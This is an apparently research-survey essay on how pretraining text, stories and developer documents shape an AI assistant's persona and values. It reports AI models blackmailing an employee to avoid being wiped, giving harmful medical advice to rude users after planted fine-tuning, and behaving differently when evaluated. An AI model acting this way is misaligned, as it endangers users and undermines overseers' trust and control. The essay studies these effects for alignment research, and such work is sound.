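Eighty-one prompts tested for this behaviour. Nine asked for the year, and the others asked about the present day in other ways, such as by asking whether the model was a chatbot or where most people buy food nowadays. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it came from the past. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model used in the search, scored exactly 0 before fine-tuning.

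Across all eight behaviours, the search produced 6,575 datasets that passed the researchers' checks. They then trained five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on each dataset. Of the datasets that induced the historical persona, 85% also did so in all five models; the equivalent figure for all behaviours together was 72%. The shift to the past therefore generalises across models, probably because models from different companies learn associations between ways of writing and historical periods from similar text.

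The bar for counting a dataset was low, though. Because the small model's starting score was zero, a dataset could pass with only three replies out of 81 showing any sign of the past. Ye and colleagues say many of their datasets have modest effects, and some don't reproduce the effect when they retrain the model. The 85% figure means the shift often appears in other models, but not that those models consistently speak from the nineteenth century.

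The study also makes it hard to attribute these personas to a developer's intentions. When 21 machine-learning researchers read a selection of the datasets and guessed which behaviour each would induce, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. These trials covered all eight behaviours, so they don't show how well people can predict the historical one. But a developer who trained a model on such data for an ordinary purpose could easily make its persona assume the wrong century without meaning to.

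### Whether the old beliefs are held or only voiced

An assistant that says it is 1882 may have adopted the beliefs of 1882, or it may be playing a part while still representing those beliefs as false. We can't tell which from its answers alone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) therefore also examines models' internal activity. One of the roles it uses is Charles Darwin in 1882, who says he knows nothing of DNA and readily asserts that species change through natural selection.

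They mainly used a *truth probe*, a simple statistical classifier trained to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones by the activity each produced inside the model. They calibrated its score so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. "Belief" here is shorthand for these scores and for how the model behaves. The researchers don't claim that a model literally believes anything.

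The experiment used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of a period. Each persona had two sets of 120 statements that are false by today's standards. The persona would have accepted the first set and rejected the second, which covered the same topics. Darwin's first set, for example, included the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. If role-play made a model less careful about truth in general, both sets should score higher. If it changed the model's beliefs to match the period, mainly the first set should.

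Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in several ways. The mildest was a system prompt describing the character. They also placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, or fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. In a more intensive method called character training, they fine-tuned models on a written description of the character's worldview, then on the character's reflections on itself. For comparison, they used models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, as other models had after training on insecure code.

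They also tested how firmly a model stood by a false claim. They wrote the claim into the model's turn, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row concerns different false claims, many of them about atrocities or AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

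| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The last probe score is for claims about historical atrocities, which rose the most.)

The models trained on 300 answers seem to have voiced their characters' false beliefs much more than they held them. They answered as the character in 98.4% of their replies to questions about name, birthplace and era. But their internal scores for the character's false beliefs hardly rose, and they usually gave those beliefs up when challenged, often while still speaking in character. When challenged on claims that were accepted in the period and are still true, they defended the claims 64.9% of the time.

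Still, the role had some effect on the scores, since under every method false claims that the character would have accepted scored higher than matched claims it would have rejected. In the challenge test, the models trained on 300 answers defended the latter only 0.5% of the time, whereas Llama defended such claims 13.5% of the time after character training. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. How far a model holds a persona's beliefs therefore depends on how the developer produced the persona, even when the conversation sounds equally convincing.

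The probe may respond partly to how plausible or familiar a statement is. This is a particular problem for old beliefs, because claims that educated people once accepted tend to sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues reduce this worry by comparing scores before and after training, and by showing that the probe and the challenge test tend to agree on individual statements, though the correlation is a modest 0.21. Using both tests is more convincing than using either alone.

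They did not test a model fine-tuned on bird names. Such a model speaks from another period, like their role-players, but like the malicious models, it was changed by narrow training data that named no character. There is a case for either outcome, so whether it holds the nineteenth-century beliefs it voices remains open. The answer is simpler for TypewriterLM, which was trained only on old text. If no later science leaked into that text, the model has no modern view of the aether to return to when challenged.

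The two behavioural tests also suggest that Gemini treated the wrong year as true rather than merely stating it. Gemini 3 defended 2024 when Karpathy challenged it, and in jefftk's examples the model reasoned from 2024 when it classified real products as speculation. No one had asked it to play a part. A few conversations are weaker evidence than the hundreds of scored trials in the role-play study, but they contrast with the behaviour of the fine-tuned historical characters, which usually gave up their false beliefs when told that experts disagreed.

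## Stories about people and what the assistant takes from them

Training a model only on old text replaces its whole background at once, so it is hard to tell which texts affect which traits. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a narrower intervention, in which researchers further trained finished assistants on a few thousand short stories about people and checked what the Assistant had picked up. The stories had no AI characters and contained no statements about the Assistant, so they changed the background but not the specification.

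### Bees, crows and how to plant a trait

A language model wrote each story in two steps. First it wrote a dialogue in which one person usually asks another for help. Then it added narration about the setting and the characters' movements. This let the researchers keep a dialogue fixed and change only the narration. Most stories were 500 to 1,000 words long and had little plot.

Each story became a training example in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with it. The user's request never mentioned the trait the researchers had planted. The researchers fine-tuned either OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 on these examples. In most tests, another model then played a user who chatted about ordinary topics, such as bathroom tiles or a weekend in Rome, and never asked for a story.

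Many of the planted traits were deliberately odd. In one set of stories, a helpful character who is told not to do something starts working facts about bees into every reply. If the Assistant does the same after training, it must have learned the habit from the stories, because being told not to do something is no reason to mention bees. A change in an ordinary trait, such as impatience, could be a side effect of the fine-tuning. The researchers call the odd behaviours *tracers* because they can have one kind of character talk about bees and another kind talk about crows, then see whose habit the Assistant has adopted.

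### Harmful advice after an insult

One experiment planted a harmful trait in stories where the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. In the other stories, everyone stays polite and the advice stays good. The three datasets had 6,000 stories each, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were the harmful kind. The test conversations covered twelve problems that were not in the stories, including an insulin dose and a circuit breaker that kept tripping.

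After training on the dataset with 100 harmful stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A copy trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations, and the original model did in 0.3%. Fewer than 2% of the stories were therefore enough to change how the Assistant treated rude users.

It is less clear that the Assistant had learned to sabotage. An assistant may also drop good advice because an angry user seems to reject it, and Kimi-K2.6 sometimes did this even before the fine-tuning. So the researchers ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. A user mentions a severe reaction to the painkiller naproxen, later calls the Assistant a stupid robot, and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen.

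In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the unsafe option after training on 100 harmful stories. After training on 2,000, it recommended that option to rude users between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the question. Kimi-K2.6 did so between 3.2% and 21.5% of the time after training on only 100 stories. The harmful trait carries over from the stories, but GPT-4.1's 16% may include conversations in which it was only giving in.

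### A preference that no character states

Another experiment planted a preference, which is more like the Assistant's favourite season. The helper in these stories gives good advice both on spreadsheets and on coping with grief or job loss. He never expresses a preference, and only the narration suggests one. In a story where he dislikes spreadsheets, his fingers pause mid-keystroke when someone mentions them. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either found a stated preference.

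They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories in which the helper likes spreadsheets and dislikes emotional support, on 4,000 with the opposite pattern, or on 4,000 with neutral narration. Then they asked the Assistant which of two tasks it preferred. The table shows the average probability that it chose the first task in each pair.

| Choice | Before fine-tuning | Neutral stories | Helper likes spreadsheets | Helper dislikes spreadsheets |
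|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles over comforting books and films | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

The stories never mentioned the tasks in the second row. A memorized link between helpers and spreadsheets wouldn't explain why the model favoured Sudoku, so it seems to have learned a broader preference for analytical work. When Latin and botany replaced the original tasks, the model chose Latin 81% of the time after stories in which the helper liked it and 22% after stories in which the helper didn't. The figures were 84% and 28% when the choice was between Ancient Greek and zoology.

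The Assistant had to answer with a single letter, so the test doesn't show that it would volunteer a preference. Fine-tuning on stories can also shift the answers regardless of their content. GPT-4.1 moved away from spreadsheets even after neutral stories, for reasons the researchers did not investigate. The safest comparison is therefore between the two opposite sets of stories, where the difference for GPT-4.1 was also large (67% against 19%).

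To learn this preference, a model has to take two steps. First, it must infer from the helper's pause over the keyboard that the helper dislikes spreadsheets, much as readers infer that Tom feels guilty about the stolen money. Ordinary knowledge of people is enough for this step. Second, it must attribute the same dislike to the Assistant, which has no fingers, and knowledge of people doesn't explain why the model should do that.

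### Whose habits the Assistant adopts

The Assistant copies some characters more than others. To measure the difference, the researchers combined 4,000 stories about a helpful, polite character with 4,000 about a rival. Half the stories of each kind included a trigger, an instruction not to do something. After the trigger, the helpful character talked about bees and the rival about crows. The researchers swapped the animals in a second dataset, so that averaging the results would cancel out any advantage from one animal being easier to learn.

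When the rival was dismissive and unhelpful, Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful character's tracer in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. The gap was smallest, at about 30% to 20%, when the rival was the polite person asking for help. The researchers call this the *affinity effect*. It also appeared when the trigger was rudeness and the tracers were pirate talk and Shakespearean English.

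When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal, so the model had learned both habits. In another experiment, the rival character was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one, the rival's tracer generally became more common and the helpful character's became rarer.

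The effect also appeared without post-training, in a base model (DeepSeek-V3.1 Base) that the researchers trained on the plain text of the stories. They then used sample dialogues to introduce either a helpful AI assistant or an irritable friend called Fred. The assistant took more from helpful characters, and Fred took more from dismissive and sarcastic ones.

In preliminary experiments, the Assistant did not pick up significantly more from stories about AIs than from stories about humans. In stories written to improve an assistant, a character's manner and role may therefore matter more than whether the character is a machine. But helpful and dismissive characters also differ in unplanned ways, such as tone, so these experiments can't isolate the feature responsible.

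### The Yale sweatshirt

Universities allowed much better control. The researchers wrote stories in which the helper has a university sweatshirt or mug, with a placeholder for the university's name. They filled in the name last, using either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State. The university plays no part in the story. When the other character admits to being confused, the helper starts making comparisons with otters or octopuses.

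GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%. These averages come from two datasets whose stories differed only in the names, so the researchers could not have made the elite helpers cleverer or kinder by accident.

The size of the effect varies. Elite helpers had more influence in all six versions with GPT-4.1, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the animals and the amount of narration. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap was 44.7% to 13.0% under one training set-up but almost vanished, at 26.5% to 23.3%, under another in which each example changed the model more. That second set-up was the one in which Kimi-K2.6 had clearly favoured helpful characters over dismissive ones. A character's university therefore seems to influence the model less reliably than the character's manner.

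The researchers then replaced the animals with moral views. In each of 6,000 stories, a character argues for prioritising either safeguarding future generations or helping people alive today. The advocates of one view are associated with elite universities and the advocates of the other aren't. In a control dataset, the researchers assigned the universities at random. The table shows how often each model favoured future generations, first in free answers and then when choosing between two invented charities.

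| Training | GPT-4.1, answers | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, answers | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite advocates favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite advocates favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

In every column, the model favoured the future more when the elite characters did, by 13 to 34 points. But reading the debates often changed the answers more than the characters' universities did. Kimi-K2.6 also favoured the future no less when elite characters argued for the present than it did in the random condition. The university names clearly have an effect, but these results don't support the idea that the Assistant simply believes whatever graduates of elite universities say.

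### Resembling a graduate and being one

Nobody specified an education for the Assistant, and the real system never went to university. The experiment supports only the claim that a habit learned from elite characters spreads to the Assistant more easily than the same habit learned from other characters. It doesn't show that the model believes the Assistant graduated from Yale. If the model did believe that, we would expect signs of it elsewhere, such as mentions of lectures or old classmates. A reader can likewise find Holmes similar to an Oxford don without thinking he taught at Oxford.

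*Story Imprinting* makes only the weaker claim. After training, the Assistant nearly always continued to present itself as an AI, even while it was talking about animals. The researchers explain the transfer through the model's internal state just after the trigger. In the stories, the tracer follows this state. If the state in an ordinary conversation is similar enough, the tracer follows there too:

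state after trigger in a story → tracer

similar state after trigger in a conversation → tracer

This explanation is informative for helpful characters because we have other evidence that the Assistant is helpful. For universities, it may be circular, because the only evidence that the model represents the Assistant as similar to Yale graduates is that the Assistant picks up their habits, which is what the similarity is supposed to explain. Measuring similarity independently, from the model's internal activity, would help.

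The researchers offer two possible reasons for such a similarity. The Assistant may resemble elite graduates incidentally, because it is an expert on many technical subjects, or representing it that way may have improved its performance during post-training. They doubt that the model is merely deferring to prestigious sources, since earlier work found that a source's credibility had little effect on which planted facts a model came to believe. However, that work used documents about a single claim, not conflicting claims from rival sources. The otter experiment is a better reason for doubt, because it involves no claim to defer to.

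Other evidence comes from asking assistants directly. In September 2026, ChatGPT often answered "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* reports that ChatGPT's 2025 image model, when asked to draw itself as a human, kept producing a man with glasses who looked like a Bay Area programmer. Both requests were worded as if the Assistant were a person, just as the prefilled words in the paperclip case were worded as if it had a secret goal. The answers therefore show what kind of person the model describes when the prompt requires one.

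Claude sometimes supplies such details with less prompting. Guive writes in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* that Claude loves Caffè Strada, a café in Berkeley, and lists *The Feynman Lectures* and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* among its favourite books. These tastes suit someone who might own a Yale sweatshirt. But assistants adapt to their users, and Guive suspects this partly explains Claude's fondness for Berkeley.

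### A difficulty for the persona selection model

In Anthropic's persona selection model, training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the training stories are about someone else who talks about bees when told not to do something. They should make it more likely that the Assistant does this too only if an Assistant with that habit would be more likely to write them, and an Assistant without it could write them as well. An Assistant obsessed with bees might put them in its fiction more often, but the same dataset has just as many stories about crows, so this can't explain why the Assistant picks up the helpful character's animal over the other one.

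*Story Imprinting* therefore says that the results "complicate" the persona selection model. Training could have selected a persona who talks about bees when told not to do something only if the pretraining corpus already contained one, which is unlikely.

Someone who accepts the persona selection model could reply that the stories changed what the model expects of helpful characters in general, not which persona it selects. The Assistant is still the same helpful character, so it acquires the new habit along with other helpful characters. The base-model results support this reply, because the sample dialogues introduced the helpful assistant only after the training on stories. But anyone who makes this reply has to give up the idea that each training example works by showing what the Assistant is like, since on this account the stories worked by changing the model's general expectations.

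### Where the Assistant lies among 275 characters

Researchers can also look for resemblance inside a model. *The Assistant Axis* did this for three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. For each role, they discarded out-of-character answers and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get a *role vector*, a long list of numbers that represents the model playing that role.

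They next looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and more fantastical or romantic ones such as bard were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the reviewer's end. On the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. The researchers also defined a direction that marks the Assistant specifically:

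Assistant Axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

To find out what this direction meant before post-training, the researchers added it to the activity of two base models, a technique called *steering*, and had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to". Stronger steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists, consultants and similar professionals, and fewer about religious callings. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

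This fits the affinity effect, because characters who give patient advice resemble the professionals at the Assistant's end. It may also help explain the university result, since many consultants and analysts have good degrees. But the 275 roles did not include graduates of particular universities, so the study doesn't provide the independent measure needed for the university result.

Steering Qwen away from the Assistant made it invent human biographies. When a system prompt told it that it was an economist and a user asked where it came from, the unsteered model named Alibaba, its real developer. The steered model answered that it was born in São Paulo. Given the role of a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Neither prompt mentioned a birthplace or a career. Once the model stopped treating the speaker as an AI, it filled these gaps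 with details typical of a person.

Ordinary conversation can have a milder effect of the same kind. Coding questions kept the models near the Assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own awareness moved them away from it. A reply's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on the previous reply's position. Testers who ask about an unspecified trait after a philosophical discussion may therefore get a different character's answer than they would after a coding task.

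The study's two main limits are that a single direction can't capture everything about a persona and that none of the three models was at the frontier. It also shows only where the Assistant lies among the roles the researchers thought to include.

### Part English teacher, part robot

*Many Are My Names* breaks the Assistant into smaller parts using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a model's activity at each point as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called *features*, often correspond to something recognizable, such as a childlike tone or the idea of teaching.

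The researchers collected 42,500 short replies from Google's small model Gemma-3-4B. The model answered as the Assistant in some, played a character in others (Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog called Poppy), and wrote a story in the rest. The researchers kept features that were active often enough and differed between these settings. To learn what each feature did, they strengthened and weakened it and had another model describe how the output changed.

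For features of tone and subject matter, they measured the overlap between the Assistant and each character X:

overlap = P(feature belongs to both) ÷ (P(belongs to the Assistant) × P(belongs to X))

Chance would give a score of 1. Jane, a caring teacher, scored highest, with 1.94 in the model's middle layer and 2.03 in a later one, where the robot scored 0.37. But a small group of features that make a character behave like the Assistant, for example by offering help or describing itself as an AI, were strongest in the robot among the four characters.

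This placement is rough because it rests on only four characters. The messages in the dataset were also emotional, which invites a caring tone, and a doctor or a librarian might have come closer than Jane. Still, the result fits how assistants call themselves AIs when asked but write "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. An assistant's statements about what it is and its manner of speaking can come from different sources.

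One finding seems to conflict with *Story Imprinting*. The characters that Gemma played kept the Assistant's core features, but the characters in its stories almost entirely lacked them. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B. If story characters share so little with the Assistant, it is odd that their habits spread to it.

The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, which could have included a feature for kindness or competence that the Assistant shares with story characters. Their stories were also about characters expressing emotions, whereas the helpers in the other study give advice throughout, as the Assistant does. Running the same analysis on the stories about bees and crows would show whether those helpers activate the Assistant's features.

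### Shared belief or carry-over

The tracers fit carry-over between stories, which is why Lewis's dragon Scrulch breathes fire, much better than they fit shared belief. No community believes that helpful people start talking about bees when someone forbids them something, and only the stories make that link. The affinity effect also suggests an answer to Lewis's open question about which stories count. Stories with a character who behaves like the Assistant apparently matter most for it.

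The fine-tuned models may, however, have come to believe something false about real people. To test this, one could ask them what a real teacher would do if a pupil told her not to use the blackboard. If a model predicts that she would mention bees, the stories have changed its beliefs about people. If it predicts an ordinary reply but still mentions bees itself when a user forbids something, it has picked up the habit from the stories without the false belief.

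Carry-over can't fully explain the universities. It explains how the otters got from the stories to the Assistant, but nothing in the stories favoured the characters with Yale sweatshirts, so that preference must have existed before the fine-tuning. It most likely came from the common belief that knowledgeable people went to good universities, which the model could have learned from its corpus. As with the sugar answer, this belief applies to the Assistant only if we ignore that it is an AI. If the researchers' suggestion about post-training is right, however, the preference comes from what earned good grades, and shared belief matters less.

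It is harder to tell whether ordinary training works the same way. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study that estimated which pretraining documents most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a man struggling to survive in the desert, so the assistant seems to have drawn on a human character in a real corpus. But real corpora dilute such stories with a vast amount of other text. When *Story Imprinting* tested this by mixing its own stories about rival characters into text resembling a pretraining corpus, the characters' habits transferred much more weakly to the base model's personas.

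## Documents written by the developer about its own assistant

The stories in *Story Imprinting* left out the Assistant. A developer can also write documents that describe the Assistant, or AI systems in general, and train the model on them like ordinary books and articles. Such documents help show whether a developer's intentions alone can fill an assistant's gaps. If so, an assistant should acquire traits that its developer wants but never puts into anything the model learns from. Otherwise, only what the developer writes or rewards should matter, even when it differs from what the developer wants.

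### Pangolin answers in German

A language model can learn a description of a character without behaving like that character. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could act on such descriptions, using seven invented chatbots. Pangolin answers every question in German, Albatross gives wrong answers, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the seven chatbots, without any examples of their replies, and then gave the models a question and a chatbot's name. To succeed as Pangolin, a model had to answer an English question in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

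After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3's average accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. When they instead used 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a description when asked about it in new words, but they were less able to act on it.

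Berglund and colleagues compare a model in this position to an actor with amnesia. If Brad Pitt forgets who he is and reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, he won't look for the medicine until he realizes he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a document about Pangolin affects the model's replies only if the model connects Pangolin with the character whose lines it is writing. In a harder test, the prompt identified Pangolin only indirectly, for example by naming its maker, and no model averaged more than 9%.

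Hua and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2025 with a real model's name. According to Marks and colleagues, Hua's team trained Llama Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, on documents about its own coding habits. The documents stated that the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of value each variable holds) to Python code only when someone is evaluating it. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. No common belief links type hints to evaluations, so the documents are the only plausible source of the habit. But documents about Qwen3's supposed mistakes in chemistry had a much weaker effect.

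Other people also write about a developer's assistant, and they may contradict the developer. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included a description without a source, which agreed with one of the two. When TechNews matched the unsourced description for all 40, the model repeated TechNews's account of the other 20 in 98% of cases. When it matched for three-quarters of the 40, the model did so in 92% of cases. The test measured only what the model recalled, not how it behaved. Still, if models favor sources that the rest of their training data has supported, a developer's account of its assistant will have extra influence only if other training data agrees with it.

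### Good and bad machines in the corpus

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* were about AI systems in general and named no particular assistant. To test whether a model would pick up the conduct that its corpus attributes to AIs, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each gave an AI a choice between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

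For 2,671 of these questions, the researchers had other models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They made up about 1% of a model's training text, and portrayed AIs either all well or all badly. On these questions, bad portrayals raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and good portrayals lowered it to 9%.

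The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents. On these, good portrayals lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but bad ones left it at 40%, so only the good examples carried over to new situations. The researchers also trained a model on a corpus with most writing about AI removed. Its rates were 31% and 22% on the two groups of questions. Ordinary writing about AI therefore seems to make an assistant's choices worse, but removing it helped less than adding good examples.

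The effect survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with good portrayals did so 9% of the time. Even the model with bad portrayals ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training can correct bad behavior more easily if the model learned it clearly beforehand. But other ways of adding bad portrayals left models worse after post-training.

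These documents described what AIs do, and the model learned to make the same choices as those AIs. The documents didn't have to state what a developer wanted. The developer's intentions explain why the documents exist, but the model could have learned the same behavior from identical documents written by someone with no plans for it.

### Comments in the assistant's own voice

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build the persona into pretraining. They began with a constitution, a list of numbered articles stating the values they wanted. They gave another model the first part of a pretraining document, and it wrote a short first-person comment citing any articles that applied. The researchers inserted these comments, which averaged 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. A special marker came before each comment and later introduced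 the assistant's replies in conversation. The model was therefore trained on its future character's reactions to thousands of subjects before it was trained on that character's conversations with users.

The researchers compared models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One model's training data included the comments throughout pretraining, another's included the same comments only in the final stage, and another's included none. All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with replies written to fit the constitution.

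One test used moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that the results of a trial of a life-saving drug are fabricated, and it can report this or keep quiet so that patients still get the drug. The model with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments and 19 points less often than the model with comments only at the end. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the other two favoured learning and creativity.

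In a further experiment, the researchers chose five articles of the constitution. For each one, they removed every post-training conversation that cited it, then checked whether the finished assistant would cite it anyway. The model with comments throughout still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did. The pretraining text therefore partly filled the gap left by post-training.

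The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the comments. When Minder and colleagues used the original replies from public datasets instead of replies that fitted the constitution, most of it disappeared. Like the amnesiac actor, the model had learned the character but no longer spoke as that character. Minder and colleagues call the missing link *persona binding*.

The wording of the comments also made a difference. In models about half the size, comments in the third person did little to improve scores on the constitution, so it may matter whether a developer describes the assistant or writes in its voice. However, these are small models, and the researchers scored them by the probability of each option because small models often hedge or refuse when they can answer freely.

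The two studies found different effects of timing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good portrayals only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, but in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, comments added late had no effect on how the model handled the dilemmas. One possible reason is that the portrayals showed AIs facing choices much like those in the test, whereas the comments were about whatever each document covered. A model may need more training to apply general remarks on truthfulness to a decision about a drug trial.

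### How a constitution could help to constitute Claude

Marks and colleagues think that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote, is a design document that also "plays a role in constituting Claude". According to the persona selection model, post-training draws out a character that the model can already represent, so it helps if the training corpus contains a suitable one. Few fictional characters are at ease with being switched off, work alongside many copies of themselves or don't mind lacking a lasting memory. The constitution describes such a character, and training on it gives the model a new archetype to draw on.

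This is close to what an author does. Holmes plays the violin because Doyle wrote that he does, and writing it was enough to make it true in the stories. The developer can specify in the constitution that Claude is calm about being switched off, but the model may still write lines for a character who panics. The constitution shapes the assistant that users meet only if training makes the model write Claude's lines as the document describes.

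*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's progress with this. The main test was a set of fictional scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. In one, an assistant that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes threatened to expose him. The researchers concluded that most of these models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its corpus about how an AI would act, as it seems to have done with the paperclips.

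Some of the good conduct that Anthropic trained into Claude Sonnet 4 was apparently tied to the name Claude and carried over less fully to other AI characters. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude.

The researchers then trained models on documents about the constitution and on clearly fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Training on the largest such dataset reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention situations like Kyle's, so the models were filling a gap. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model tries out replies and is trained to favour those that earn a higher score, called a reward.

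Kutasov and colleagues also tried turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude and the assistant gives the same information. The documents taught the facts better than the conversations did. The researchers suggest that a model normally gains knowledge from documents and learns from chats how to use that knowledge. An assistant that states unfamiliar things about itself in a chat might therefore teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

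Even so, the models didn't fully take on the character. Their answers fitted the constitution better when the researchers asked "What does Claude think?" than when they asked "What do you think?", and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. A developer that checks only whether its assistant can describe Claude correctly will therefore overestimate how well the assistant fits that description.

### Whether post-training overrides the corpus

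In his reply to *the void*, Evan Hubinger guessed that the corpus shifts the odds of a bad persona by only a couple of bits, while post-training shifts them by many orders of magnitude. This implies that developers need not worry much about the corpus. But he also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, in which text about AIs makes a considerable difference.

The published rates make a rough check possible. If a model behaves badly at rate r, the odds of bad behaviour are r ÷ (1 − r), and:

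improvement in bits = log₂(odds before ÷ odds after)

| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Improvement in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad portrayals of AI in pretraining | 45% | 51% | −0.3 | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Good portrayals of AI in pretraining | 45% | 9% | 3.0 | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Post-training and a system prompt, ordinary corpus | 45% | 34% | 0.7 | *Alignment Pretraining* |
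| Documents on the constitution, with stories | 65% | 19% | 3.0 | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% | 0.7 | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Such examples with better reasoning | 22% | 3% | 3.2 | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Examples of advising users on dilemmas | 22% | about 1% | 4.8 | Kutasov and colleagues |

The tests differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Hubinger's guess about the corpus fits the results well, since bad portrayals moved the odds by less than one bit and even good ones moved them by only three. His guess about post-training fits less well. In the last three rows, where the training used conversations, the effects are about as large as those of documents, whereas a factor of a million would be about 20 bits.

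This should not count as a refutation, for two reasons. First, fewer than a tenth of the post-training examples in *Alignment Pretraining* concerned safety, and those dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or offensive content. They barely addressed deception and power-seeking, which were the subject of the test. Second, no test of this size could detect a shift of 20 bits, which would reduce a 45% rate of bad choices to about one in 1.2 million. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of the blackmail tests, which is compatible with an enormous effect. But Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.5 on documents about its constitution, so the result can't be attributed to post-training alone.

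The rows on temptations show that the content of post-training matters as much as its amount. In Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, the assistant resisted temptation in every one of about 10,000 examples, yet the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the replies also showed the assistant thinking through its values. In the most efficient dataset, the *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of temptations.

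Training on the temptations also fixed less than it seemed to. Anthropic used data of that kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Lindsey (2026) describes this sort of failure in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

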